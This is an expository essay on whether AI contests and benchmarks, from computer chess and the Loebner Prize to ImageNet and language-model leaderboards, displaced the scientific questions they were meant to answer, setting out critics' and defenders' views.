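# When Winning the Contest Replaced the Scientific Question in AI Research

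## Showcases, benchmarks and the questions behind them

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took up chess as a simple system for studying thought, much as geneticists had used the fruit fly to study heredity.

The comparison of chess to the fruit fly goes back to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod. According to *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), a history of computer chess, Kronrod made it in 1965 to justify the expensive computer time he was spending on correspondence chess at a Soviet physics institute. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, borrowed the phrase and explained the reasoning in a 1989 talk, *The Fruitfly on the Fly*. Although elephants are far more useful than fruit flies and nobody wants a better fly, flies breed a new generation in two weeks, thousands fit in a bottle, and they cost little to feed.

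In much AI research, people with a large question, such as how thinking works or what it takes to see, have picked a small task on which they can measure success and competed at it. The best-known contests include the chess match won by IBM's computer Deep Blue, the quiz show won by IBM's Watson, the ImageNet competition in image recognition, and the public rankings of today's language models. Researchers have argued for decades over whether competing helped answer the large question or replaced it.

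### The terms

A *showcase* is a public contest or demonstration with a clear winner, which its organisers use to show progress in a field. Deep Blue's 1997 match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, is an example.

The *founding question* is the scientific question researchers said they were pursuing before they turned to winning the contest, such as how a strong player finds a good move. *Displacement* occurs when researchers shift their effort from the founding question to winning, and the win does not answer it.

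A *benchmark* is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, use the example of MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits. The system has to name the digit in each small greyscale image, and its score is the share it gets right. The best methods now reach about 99.87 percent, and researchers regard MNIST as solved.

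A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of systems by benchmark score. The leaderboard for the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting how customers would rate films, showed how close each team was to the score needed to win a million dollars. Orr and Kang (2024) report in *AI as a Sport* that participants sat refreshing the page in the last hours of the contest.

*Training data* are the examples a system learns from, and *test data* are the examples its builders hold back to score it. Orr and Kang trace what is probably the first documented split of this kind to the 1960s, when a researcher named Bledsoe trained a character-reading program on the handwriting of 40 people and tested it on that of ten others.

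Builders test a system on data held back from training because it can do well on its training examples simply by memorising them. If the test examples are a fresh random sample, the test score is unlikely to differ by more than a certain margin from the accuracy the system would show on an endless supply of similar examples. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) gives this margin. It is proportional to 1/√*n* for one system scored on *n* test examples, and to √(log *k* / *n*) for *k* systems scored on the same examples, so it grows very slowly as systems are added. With 10,000 test examples and 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points for one system and about 2.3 points for a thousand. One test set can therefore serve many competitors if they settle on their systems before they see any scores, but in practice they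 look at the score, change the system and try again.

When a builder refines a program over and over against the same test, the score rises partly because the program now fits those particular examples. Hardt and Recht quote a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart that calls this problem "training on the testing data." It is one cause of the effect known as *Goodhart's law*, in which a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure.

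The *common task framework* is the practice of having teams compete on shared data under one score. For example, every laboratory might receive the same recordings, and a neutral referee would score their transcripts of other recordings they had never heard. DARPA, the US defence research agency, spread the practice from the 1980s, starting with contests in speech recognition.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematics benchmark that reuses questions from an exam taken without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can do arithmetic with larger numbers. A test can have low construct validity on the day it is released, whereas Goodhart's law takes effect only after people have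 competed on the test, usually for some time.

### Why researchers settle for a proxy

Nobody can score intelligence directly. According to Bean and colleagues, benchmark designers instead choose a phenomenon, find a task that seems to require it, and set a rule for scoring the answers. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and an answer scores only if it matches the correct one exactly. The phenomenon is often hard to define. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that, among those that defined what they were measuring, 47.8 percent used a disputable definition.

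In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history based partly on 45 interviews, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that from the field's founding workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 onward, nobody could agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant. McCarthy thought intelligence was reasoning by consistent logical rules. Marvin Minsky thought it would emerge from many limited modules interacting, and Frank Rosenblatt wanted to build it out of brain-like artificial neurons. They had no common measure to show which approach was ahead, and the schools developed separately.

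Games let researchers start work without first defining thought. Claude Shannon, who in 1950 published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, liked chess because its moves and goal are sharply defined, and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. People generally agreed that chess took thinking. Shannon reasoned that if a machine played well, they would have to either admit that machines could think or narrow what they meant by "thinking".

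Shared data also revealed errors that researchers working alone had missed. Around 1960, according to Orr and Kang, several American laboratories had programs for reading handwritten characters, and each had tested its program only on its own samples. One method had a reported accuracy of 78.4 percent. When two researchers at Bell Labs reproduced it on a new set of characters, which they later sent to anyone who asked, its accuracy was 19.6 percent.

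Benchmarks also addressed a funding problem. In the early decades DARPA gave large grants to a few laboratories with hardly any conditions, and it had little way of knowing what it was getting. Koch and Peterson cite an official history in which program managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they went by the speaker's body language and nervousness and by how other grant-holders in the room reacted. Veterans of language research remember something similar, and one interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) summed up the performance metric of the time as "Oh my God it does that?" Researchers promised too much, and by the late 1980s much of the funding had gone. A benchmark score that rose from year to year was something a sceptical official could check.

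Chess had long supplied such numbers, while researchers in language or reasoning had nothing comparable to show. Chess had a rating system and regular tournaments, and Ensmenger points out that faster hardware made the standard chess programs stronger almost automatically.

People who wanted visible results did not always favour small experimental problems, though. In *AI as Sport* (1997), McCarthy recalled explaining to a DARPA program manager in the 1970s how a student's program for discovering checkmating combinations contributed to the recognition of complex patterns in general. The manager accepted the point but asked that the student leave DARPA out of the acknowledgements. McCarthy also suspected that large companies found computer chess easier to justify as publicity than as research. If he was right, these companies had more use for the match than for the experiment, and a proxy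 that scientists had chosen for research could survive because it brought publicity.

### Four checks for displacement

Whether a contest displaced its founding question is partly a matter of record, and the same four checks apply to every case:

1. What question did researchers state before the contest?
2. Did the winning method bear on that question?
3. Did the method, or the ranking of the competitors, carry over to other tasks?
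4. Did work on the question continue after the win?

The question has to be stated before the win, because afterward it is easy to find one that the win happens to answer. In 1958, well before the famous chess match, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw wrote that they valued a chess program as a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes", and Ensmenger notes that they insisted it make good moves for the right reasons. Some contests had no scientific question to displace. Netflix offered a million dollars for predictions 10 percent more accurate than its own system's. A team delivered them in 2009, but the company never used the winning model because the gain did not seem worth the engineering.

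A contest result doesn't show how the machine chose its moves, so the method has to be checked separately. Shannon had described two ways for a machine to choose a move. One is *brute-force search*, which examines very many continuations, and the other is to follow only a few promising lines, as strong human players do. A win counts the same either way, but the two methods would provide very different evidence about how people think.

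*Carry-over* is how far a method or ranking that won one contest holds on other tasks or data. Freiesleben and Zezulka break the move from a score to a general claim into steps, each with its own conditions. Take MNIST again:

- The first step goes from the test score to new digits collected in the same way. It needs little beyond fresh test data and enough of them.
- The next goes to other collections of handwriting, and it needs results from those collections.
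- The last goes to reading handwriting in general. For that somebody has to argue that naming single digits in small grey images captures what we mean by reading handwriting, and no further score can settle the matter.

A benchmark can also overstate how accurate systems are but still be a good guide to which one to pick. This happens when every system does worse on new data but their order stays the same.

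The fruit fly shows why a check on what happened after a win has to cover a long period. Ensmenger relates that interest in the fly stagnated once mapping its chromosomes had become routine. Geneticists then brought wild varieties into the laboratory and took their own work outside it, and the fly became a tool for studying whole populations. Anyone who had stopped checking during the lull would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

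By definition, displacement requires both that the win left the founding question open and that effort went elsewhere, so a "no" on one check does not establish it. If the winning method has nothing to do with the founding question but other people keep working on that question with as much money as before, the contest has done it little harm. The shift in effort is much harder to prove, since nobody can observe what the same researchers would have done without the contest.

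### Three views, and the contests in dispute

Critics hold that winning displaced the founding questions. In 1997 McCarthy complained that computer chess had become like breeding racing fruit flies, and in 2026 *Position* argued that the unit of scientific value in machine learning should be the idea, not a small gain on a leaderboard. Defenders reply that the contests taught the field more than theory did. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts the critics' list of faults but still calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". A third group blames the design of particular tests and expects better ones to keep competition tied to what people want to know. Bean and colleagues' review lends support to this view.

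These are the contests and benchmarks over which they disagree, in order of starting date:

- **1986 onward:** DARPA's speech recognition program, with shared recordings and regular scoring.
- **1994 onward:** CASP, in which teams predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins.
- **1996 and 1997:** Deep Blue's two matches against Kasparov, who won the first and lost the second on 11 May 1997.
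- **2006 to 2009:** the Netflix Prize.
- **2010 to 2017:** the ImageNet challenge, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories.
- **February 2011:** Watson's win over two former champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*
- **2018 onward:** benchmarks and leaderboards for language models, among them GLUE (2018), a set of language-understanding tasks, and MMLU (2020), with its 14,042 multiple-choice questions.
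- **The 2020s:** benchmarks for *interpretability*, which is research that tries to explain how a trained model produces its outputs, and for *alignment*, which is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend.

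## The case that winning displaced the question

In June 1997, less than a month after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, *Science* published *AI as Sport*, John McCarthy's review of a book on computer chess by Monty Newborn, who had helped arrange the matches. McCarthy described the win as the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and as a major sporting event. But he argued that most people in computer chess had focused on winning tournaments "at scientific cost". He wrote that if geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing since 1910, they would have some science but mainly "very fast fruit flies".

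### What the tournament programs left out

McCarthy named three things human chess players do that he thought programs would also need to do to solve harder problems. Programmers had tried and dropped two of them, and had never managed the third.

People consider only a few promising moves, and early chess programs did the same, a method called *forward pruning*. But the programs sometimes threw out a good move. Around 1969 programmers replaced forward pruning with brute-force search, and the programs played better. Brute force was possible because a chess position has only about 40 legal moves, while a Go position can have 361. Looking six moves ahead involves about 4 billion sequences in chess and about 2 quadrillion in Go, so McCarthy concluded that a Go program has to prune.

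People also reuse their analysis. A player who has found that a knight move loses will not analyze it again after an irrelevant pawn move on the other side of the board. An early Soviet program similarly rejected moves by analogy with ones it had found to be bad in parallel positions, unless it detected something that might rehabilitate the move. Later programmers dropped this method too, and by 1997, according to McCarthy, programs spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times. Tony Marsland, a computer scientist on the panel behind *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), thought pruning by analogy would almost certainly be useful outside chess. He found it remarkable that in 15 years nobody had significantly improved it or tried even a simple form of it in a serious chess program.

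Chess programs had never been able to split a position into parts. People analyse the king's side and the queen's side somewhat separately and then consider how they interact. McCarthy asked readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. People would play almost as well as on a normal board, but a program that treats the position as a whole could not search deeply. If the wide board offered four times as many moves, looking six moves ahead would take about 4,000 times as much work (4⁶ = 4,096). Treating it as four ordinary boards would take about four times as much work, plus the effort of checking how the boards affect each other.

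In his 1989 talk on the fruit fly, McCarthy gave an example of the reasoning he found lacking in chess programs. In one endgame, White's king has to walk around a group of pawns to capture a black one. Black's king cannot interfere because it has to stay within eight squares to stop another white pawn from becoming a queen. A person who notices this can mostly ignore how Black's king moves among those squares, and would find the problem no harder if the walk were longer. McCarthy gave the position to several programs at that year's world computer championship, and they all solved it by brute force in three to twenty seconds. He wanted a theory of how a person can treat thousands of move sequences as one plan, because most planning outside chess also has to allow for other people acting at the same time.

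Parts of McCarthy's argument are shaky. In a footnote he conceded that Deep Blue did some forward pruning deep in its search. In the 1989 talk he had said that people consider a chess position as a whole and that dividing a position into parts is vital only in Go, which is hard to reconcile with the review. His forecast for Go was about half right. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did pick out promising moves. But it learned to do so by training on games, and its builders did not program it to divide the board.

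### Competitors keep what wins

The history of forward pruning shows one way a contest can displace a question. Giving up pruning in 1969 was the right choice for winning, but it removed a tool for finding out how a player recognises a promising move. Competitors choose the methods that win, even when others would teach them more, and they need not be foolish or cynical to do so. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan describes the same change of purpose more warmly, saying that a field that began as a way to understand the human mind became a quest for computing power and produced advances in several areas along the way.

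The Loebner Prize was a much less impressive contest than computer chess, but it shows the same selection more plainly. It was based on the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer, funded the competition, and its application form stated that the purpose was to further "the scientific understanding of complex human behavior". Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, was a referee at the first contest, in Boston in November 1991, and described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

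The organisers knew that no program could pass the real test, so they restricted each conversation to one topic and told the judges not to use "trickery or guile". Ten judges spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people, then ranked all eight from least to most human. Joseph Weintraub won the $1,500 prize with a program whose topic was "whimsical conversation", so its nonsensical replies could pass for whimsy. The program mostly repeated the judges' own sentences with the pronouns swapped, a trick familiar from the 1965 program ELIZA.

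Both people ranked above the program on average, but five of the ten judges classed the program as human. Three judges took one of the people, a Shakespeare enthusiast, for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare. Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, but the rules forbade this. Shieber thought Weintraub had found an elegant loophole and deserved to win.

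Loebner defended himself in *Why a Loebner Prize*, writing that his main purpose had been to develop the Turing test, which he said people had discussed for decades but nobody had formally tried. That overstates the novelty. Shieber mentions a 1972 experiment in which psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with paranoid patients and with a program imitating one, and did no better than chance at telling them apart.

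Still, the Loebner Prize displaced very little research. Almost all the entrants were amateurs, and AI researchers stayed away because they did not think winning would advance the field. Shieber had better evidence from the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of DARPA-sponsored tests for programs that process written language. He reported that entrants had moved over several years from sophisticated language processing toward spotting keywords and matching templates. These tests were part of regular research, so the move did shift research effort.

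Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, made the general version of the complaint in *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014). He asked what we learn when a program answers questions well by "cheap tricks", such as saying "no" to any question about which it can find no information, which is often the right answer. He thought the science of AI should ask what intelligent behaviour depends on and how it can be achieved, and a convincing imitation may leave both questions unanswered. He did not conclude that intelligence is only a bag of tricks, or that behaviour is the wrong thing to study.

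### Small improvements beat exploration

Contests can also make ambitious research a bad bet. The standard chess program uses *minimax*, which looks a number of moves ahead, scores the resulting positions, and works backward, assuming each player will choose their best move. A refinement called alpha–beta skips sequences of moves that cannot affect the answer. On a faster computer, the same program looks further ahead and plays better.

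Mikhail Donskoy, who had helped devise the Soviet method of analogies, and the Canadian computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer thought it unfortunate that computer chess had received "such a powerful idea so early in its formative stages" (quoted in Ensmenger). In *Perspectives on Falling from Grace* (1989), they looked back at three decades of work and found engineering passing as science, effort misspent on short-term gains, and results of little use elsewhere, although they also saw signs that the field was recovering.

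At the 1991 panel, Schaeffer explained the incentive. Someone could make the part of a program that lists legal moves 10 percent faster and expect stronger play, whereas a program that learned chess was a long-term project. Robert Levinson, who chaired the panel, was building one called Morph, which looked only one move ahead and had to discover from its own games that pieces are worth having. Morph might have helped explain how players learn to recognise patterns, but it would have had little chance in a tournament.

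The contest schedule made this worse. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989), McCarthy wrote that tournaments encouraged people to plan only one to three years ahead. Shieber illustrated the effect with an imaginary annual prize, founded in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight. A man with big springs on his shoes wins the first contest. Nobody can invent the wing in a year, so everyone builds bigger springs, and after 25 years the head of the committee reports little progress. Meanwhile, Leonardo da Vinci has been studying anatomy and the flight of birds, which will matter in the long run but would never have won the prize.

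Shieber didn't object to all prizes. In 1959 the industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for a human-powered flight around a half-mile figure of eight, and a team won it in 1977. Scientists already understood the aerodynamics and the physiology, so only a very hard engineering problem remained. Building a chess champion was also an engineering problem that suited competition well, since known methods and faster hardware were enough to solve it. Explaining how people choose moves required more than that, and an annual tournament mostly rewarded improvements that won games without helping to explain human play.

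### Sponsors pay for publicity

McCarthy complained in *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence* (1989) that chess programming had taken on the character of "a sport and of a business". He thought sponsors were partly to blame. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, he wrote that people attacked chess research as frivolous unless publicity justified the support, in which case frivolity was no objection "because most publicity is frivolous". This double standard made him more forgiving of the DARPA manager who had asked a student not to acknowledge the agency's support. New DARPA directors were always looking for projects to kill, and Senator William Proxmire's staff were looking for candidates for his Golden Fleece award, which mocked wasteful public spending. Under that scrutiny, a match against a famous grandmaster was easier to defend than a thesis on chess patterns.

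The Loebner Prize also attracted publicity. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Computer fools half of human panel", and Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, threatened to sue. Shieber observed that publicity is not the same as public understanding. The organisers had also received $80,000 in grants from the National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation, and he thought almost any other use of the money would have done as much for science.

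This is weak evidence that winning displaced the scientific question. McCarthy's account rests on anecdotes and on his suspicions about companies, and some of his complaints had nothing to do with contests. Impatient sponsors can damage research even without a contest. For example, he complained that DARPA had cancelled a robotics project in 1971 because its researchers could not promise quick results.

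### A win closes the question in public

Newborn, whose book McCarthy was reviewing, had organised computer chess tournaments for decades. He said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013) that his interest as a scientist "sort of was fulfilled" when Kasparov lost, and that this was "the end of the experiment." The match had answered whether a machine could beat the champion. The study of how people think about chess had hardly begun, but the result was reported as the end of that experiment too.

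A win can even seem to settle an unrelated argument. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day in a broad attack on AI, and noted that a ten-year-old had beaten one of them. AI researchers then arranged for him to play MacHack, an MIT program, and he lost. Ensmenger writes that they used the result to deflect his criticism, although Dreyfus had never claimed to be good at chess and his argument did not depend on his skill at the game.

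Some critics thought a win could turn attention to the scientific questions. Schaeffer hoped the champion would lose soon so that people could go back to using chess to study the basic problems of AI. Marsland predicted that defeat would draw attention to how people find good moves without searching everything. Ensmenger concludes that computer chess research did not take this turn. But chess was becoming less useful for AI research anyway. David Wilkins, another member of the 1991 panel, was already recommending Go, so researchers who left chess after 1997 may have had better reasons than the publicity about the win.

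### Did the critics move the goalposts?

Defenders of the contests reply that people say a task requires intelligence, then say it never required intelligence once a machine does it. If they do this every time, no achievement could count as evidence of intelligence.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reacted to Deep Blue's success by saying, "My God, I used to think chess required thought", and that he now realised it didn't. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that a year earlier he had told his students that computers were many years from challenging the best players. He noted that now that he and many others had been proved wrong, a lot of people were rushing to explain that Deep Blue was not actually intelligent.

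The reply is much weaker against McCarthy, who had expected the result he later criticised. In 1989 he wrote that known techniques and better hardware could plausibly beat the world champion within ten years, and he complained in the same draft that chess had failed as an experiment. He also listed ideas that few programs used, including strongly selective search, lists of bad moves, and combining separate analyses of parts of a position. These are close to the three features in his 1997 review.

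In 1991 Schaeffer predicted that conventional methods would not beat the champion for a long time, and said that even a thousandfold increase in speed would leave positions the computer could not understand. He was badly wrong about the match. But his complaint that the work was engineering and not science, which he had made eight years before Kasparov lost, did not depend on that prediction.

Shieber wrote after the Loebner contest, but Dennett had warned in 1985 that restricting the judges' questions leads people to drastically overestimate programs. Dennett later chaired a committee that imposed such restrictions.

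In 2011 Levesque proposed his own test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which pairs sentences so that a small change alters what a pronoun refers to. If a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, "it" is the trophy, and if "it" is too small, "it" is the suitcase. Choosing correctly seemed to require common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, reports that by 2019 several language models trained further on such problems scored above 90 percent. Another article, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, criticizes most systems for having been built without regard to the test's purpose, which was to understand human behaviour.

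A test is supposed to work even on people who ignore its purpose. Either the models had acquired some common sense or the test sentences had not required it, and anyone who chose the second explanation only after seeing the scores was changing the standard to fit the result. Levesque had said in 2014 that he cared about how a system produces its behaviour, so his position is consistent, but it also means that no score could have answered the question he cared about most.

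### The same complaint in 2026

The complaint reappeared in May 2026 in a position paper, *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), which argues that researchers too often optimise a single benchmark score without learning why it rose. Diaz-Rodriguez calls this "benchmark myopia". Suppose a team changes a model's design, training procedure and data, and gains a point on a leaderboard. One change may have helped a lot and another may have hurt, but the team cannot tell which from the score alone.

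The remedy is for researchers to begin with an idea about how a system works, derive a "signature" that should be visible if the idea is right, and design an experiment to look for it. In a hypothetical example from Diaz-Rodriguez, the idea is that language models stick more closely to the topic of a prompt as the prompt gets longer, and the signature is a rising similarity between prompt and output. The experiment uses prompts of 10 to 200 tokens (words or parts of words) taken from 200 private documents. It compares the models with an older kind of network that lacks the relevant mechanism and should show no such rise. If the similarity stayed flat or fell in the language models, the idea would be wrong. The test requires neither a top score nor a large computing budget.

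Cost matters more to this paper's argument than it did to McCarthy's. Diaz-Rodriguez says reviewers treat size and complexity as signs of depth, so a simple idea from a small laboratory may never be published. The paper's criticism of theory is almost as strong, because theorems about idealised models often predict nothing observable in real ones. The paper doesn't suggest that benchmarks have driven out the kind of work it recommends. Its three examples of that work come from published research, most of it from 2018 to 2020, when leaderboards were already well established.

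Diaz-Rodriguez considers the objection that researchers can unconsciously tune a tailored experiment until it confirms their favourite story, and replies that explicit signatures and control experiments can make it as rigorous as a benchmark. That seems right if researchers commit to the signature before they look at the data. But Diaz-Rodriguez also accepts patterns that are only "usually increasing", which gives researchers a lot of freedom to find the pattern they hope for. Shared tests caught on partly because researchers had too much of this freedom. Around 1960, for example, laboratories tested their character-reading programs only on their own samples.

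## The case that contests were how the field learned

Defenders of contests point out that without them, the rival schools of AI's early decades had no experiment that could settle their disputes. "We tend to have these separate empires," McCarthy said of himself and his colleagues. Minsky said of McCarthy's attempt to capture knowledge in logic, "If he wins it will be nice, but he can't." Koch and Peterson, who quote both men, argue that the field made its most dramatic progress after outsiders imposed a common score.

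### Before there were scores

J. C. R. Licklider, who directed DARPA's computing work from 1962 to 1964, believed in funding "people, not projects". MIT received $2.2 million in 1963, and for three decades leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received grants of that size every year. In the early 1970s applicants had to explain the military value of their work. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the Stanford grant-holders, recalled that what they knew about the military "could be put in a thimble". DARPA's staff found the explanations so silly that they wrote their own.

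The managers had just as much trouble judging the results, so they relied on how nervous a speaker seemed and how the room reacted. But the other grant-holders kept a "code of silence" to avoid embarrassing one another in front of the manager, according to the official history by Roland and Shiman that Koch and Peterson quote. A confident speaker with a bad idea could therefore do well.

Researchers outside the favoured laboratories could lose their funding on equally loose grounds. In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that developed the transistor, published a letter attacking research on speech recognition. He wrote that it appealed to funders in the same way as schemes for turning water into gasoline. In his account, a typical researcher builds an elaborate system that does very little or "flops in an obscure way", and nobody learns anything the next researcher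 can use. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". Pierce wanted researchers to lay the scientific foundations before building anything. After his letter, most American companies and universities dropped the general problem or left the field.

### Results that other people can check

*Fred Jelinek*, the linguist Mark Liberman's 2010 obituary of the man who led IBM's work on speech recognition from 1972, describes a different answer to Pierce. Jelinek's group ran competing programs on the same recordings and scored them automatically, by a rule fixed in advance. They judged a change to a program by whether it reduced errors, however well its inventor spoke. Liberman calls this a "nearly glamour- and deceit-proof" way to do research.

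Charles Wayne brought the method to a new DARPA speech program in 1986 and made it a competition between research groups as well as between programs. Participants had to share their methods, so the losers could adopt the winner's ideas. Many participants complained that the constant testing felt like being back in kindergarten. But newcomers could join easily because the task and data were already prepared. According to Liberman, the improving scores also helped keep the research funded for decades, even before anyone had a product that sold.

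Critics complain that contests favour small improvements over bold ideas. Liberman agrees that the improvements were small but thinks they were the main achievement, because together they made speech recognition and machine translation usable without any major breakthrough. If researchers remove only 5 percent of the remaining errors each year, about 36 percent of the original errors are left after 20 years.

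Liberman also reverses Pierce's order of work, in which scientists would first understand language and engineers would then apply what they had found. He argues that the engineers' programs can now help scientists find patterns in far more recorded speech and text than anyone could study by hand, and he compares the programs to the microscope and the telescope. If he is right, a contest can help scientists with its founding question even if it doesn't answer that question itself. In 2010 this was mostly a hope, and Liberman wrote only that the engineering "may now permit rapid scientific progress".

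In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) makes a broader version of the argument. He credits the recent progress in AI to three practices that became almost effortless at about the same time: sharing data, sharing code, and competing on a public score. A researcher can now rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing, and post the new result. Donoho thinks all three practices are necessary. Most entrants to the Netflix Prize did not share their code, so others could not build on it. Much clinical research has no common dataset because patient records are private. Researchers who share data and code but have no contest lack a defined task to get a large community working on the same problem.

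Donoho says that competing is not enough. A winning entry can be a set of random adjustments that got lucky, and no one can tell until other researchers are able to inspect it. His argument therefore strongly supports open benchmarks, but offers much less support for a single match between a company's machine and a human champion. Liberman's history raises a similar doubt about the value of public competition. Jelinek's group had fixed tests for more than a decade before DARPA made laboratories compete, so some of the benefit came from measurement and would not have required competition.

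Liberman and Donoho leave open what speech or intelligence is and ask instead which changes to a method improve a result that anyone can check. Nobody founded AI to answer this smaller question, but researchers could make steady progress on it. Contests can also reward more than prediction. Donoho describes one in which Stephen Ruberg and colleagues, with clinical trials in mind, offered $30,000 for the best method of finding subgroups in data. They used artificial data with known subgroups, so they could score more than 100 competitors on whether they had found them. A contest like this rewards finding the structure behind the data, which is closer to what the critics want.

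### The order of the methods

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning". He writes of the critics' complaints, "All of this is true," and adds that benchmarks also broke the rules of statistics. Under those rules, researchers should have locked the test data away, but they put it on the internet, where model builders downloaded popular test sets millions of times and tuned their systems against them.

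Hardt thinks contests worked because researchers could rely on the ranking of methods even when the scores were unreliable. One of his examples is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships, on which more than 15,000 papers report results. Because it was small, model builders often tried out designs on it, then enlarged the promising ones for ImageNet. Researchers later found that popular models rank in much the same order on both datasets. Hardt's group got the same order again on ImageNot, a dataset they had made as unlike ImageNet as they could.

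Suppose program A scores 90 percent on one collection of photographs and program B scores 85, and on another collection they score 70 and 64. Researchers cannot infer from these scores how well either program recognises objects in general. But if A stays ahead on one collection after another, they have learned that A is the better method for this kind of problem. Hardt considers such rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out the steps between a score and a general claim, and supporting a ranking takes fewer of them than supporting a claim about how well machines see.

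Hardt takes the scientific question to be which method is better. That suits an engineer who has to choose a method, but it would not have satisfied McCarthy. A perfectly stable ranking of chess programs would have put brute-force search first every year without helping anyone understand how a player knows which moves to ignore.

### What the wins showed about methods

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, goes further than the other defenders. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that the wins answered a scientific question. In his view, 70 years of research show that general methods that use more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge by a large margin.

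He argues that researchers usually treat the computing power available to them as fixed, so one of the few ways they can improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. This helps at first, and it is satisfying. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and much more of it becomes available in only slightly more time than a typical project takes. Built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make the extra computation harder to use. Progress levels off, and a simpler method based on search or learning eventually overtakes the program.

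Sutton gives four examples:

- **Chess:** Deep search on special hardware beat Kasparov, after most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game.
- **Go:** The same thing happened 20 years later, with search and with programs that learned by playing against themselves.
- **Speech recognition:** Statistical methods beat methods built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton dates this to a DARPA competition in the 1970s, while Koch and Peterson put the decisive wins in 1987 and 1988.
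- **Vision:** Researchers once programmed computers to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Neural networks that learn from examples now do much better.

The critics' main evidence is chess, where they say brute force won without showing how people think, so the contest failed as an experiment. Sutton says the contest succeeded, and that the researchers on the losing side "were not good losers". He regards the contents of minds as "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and thinks researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe them and look instead for methods that let a machine make its own discoveries. On this view, the scientific question is which methods keep improving as computation grows, and a contest is a reasonable way to answer it.

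AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, fits this account well. Koch and Peterson describe its design as nearly identical to that of a 1989 network. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000 in the older network. AlexNet's builders had found a way to train it on graphics cards and had many more images.

These systems still contain human knowledge, though. Sutton says that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector all over an image. People built this in because they realized that a cat in the left corner looks much like a cat in the right corner. The examples therefore suggest that a little very general knowledge lasts longer than a lot of detailed knowledge, not that built-in knowledge is useless.

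The lesson is also hard to prove wrong, because Sutton sets no deadline. If a system full of human knowledge wins today, he can call the win a short-term gain, and if a general method loses, he can say that computers aren't fast enough yet. Even if he is right about which methods win, he has not explained how people play chess, and he has given researchers a reason to stop asking.

### "A little bit" intelligent

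McDermott defended Deep Blue within days of its victory, in an essay that appeared in shortened form in the *New York Times*. Many commentators were saying that the machine showed no intelligence because it did not understand a position and only searched "blindly" through millions of sequences of moves. McDermott thought this objection would rule out every possible intelligent machine, and that mindless steps do not show that a machine is unintelligent. An explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, since otherwise it leaves the intelligent part unexplained. The brain presumably works this way too, because no single neuron is clever.

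When people told McDermott that grandmasters do not examine 200 million move sequences a second, he asked how they knew. They usually answered that grandmasters are not aware of doing so. But people are unaware of almost everything their minds do, including how they recognise a spoken word. McDermott asked readers to suppose that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the current position with 10,000 positions studied earlier. The right one "just occurs" to the grandmaster, and we call this insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, we could watch it, and the process would look as blind as Deep Blue's. McDermott concluded that if the results are essentially the same and we call one process intelligent, we should call the other intelligent too.

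His own objection to Deep Blue was that it was so narrow. It could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up or talk about the game afterward. He called it "a little bit" intelligent and compared denying that it thinks about chess to denying that an airplane flies because it does not flap its wings.

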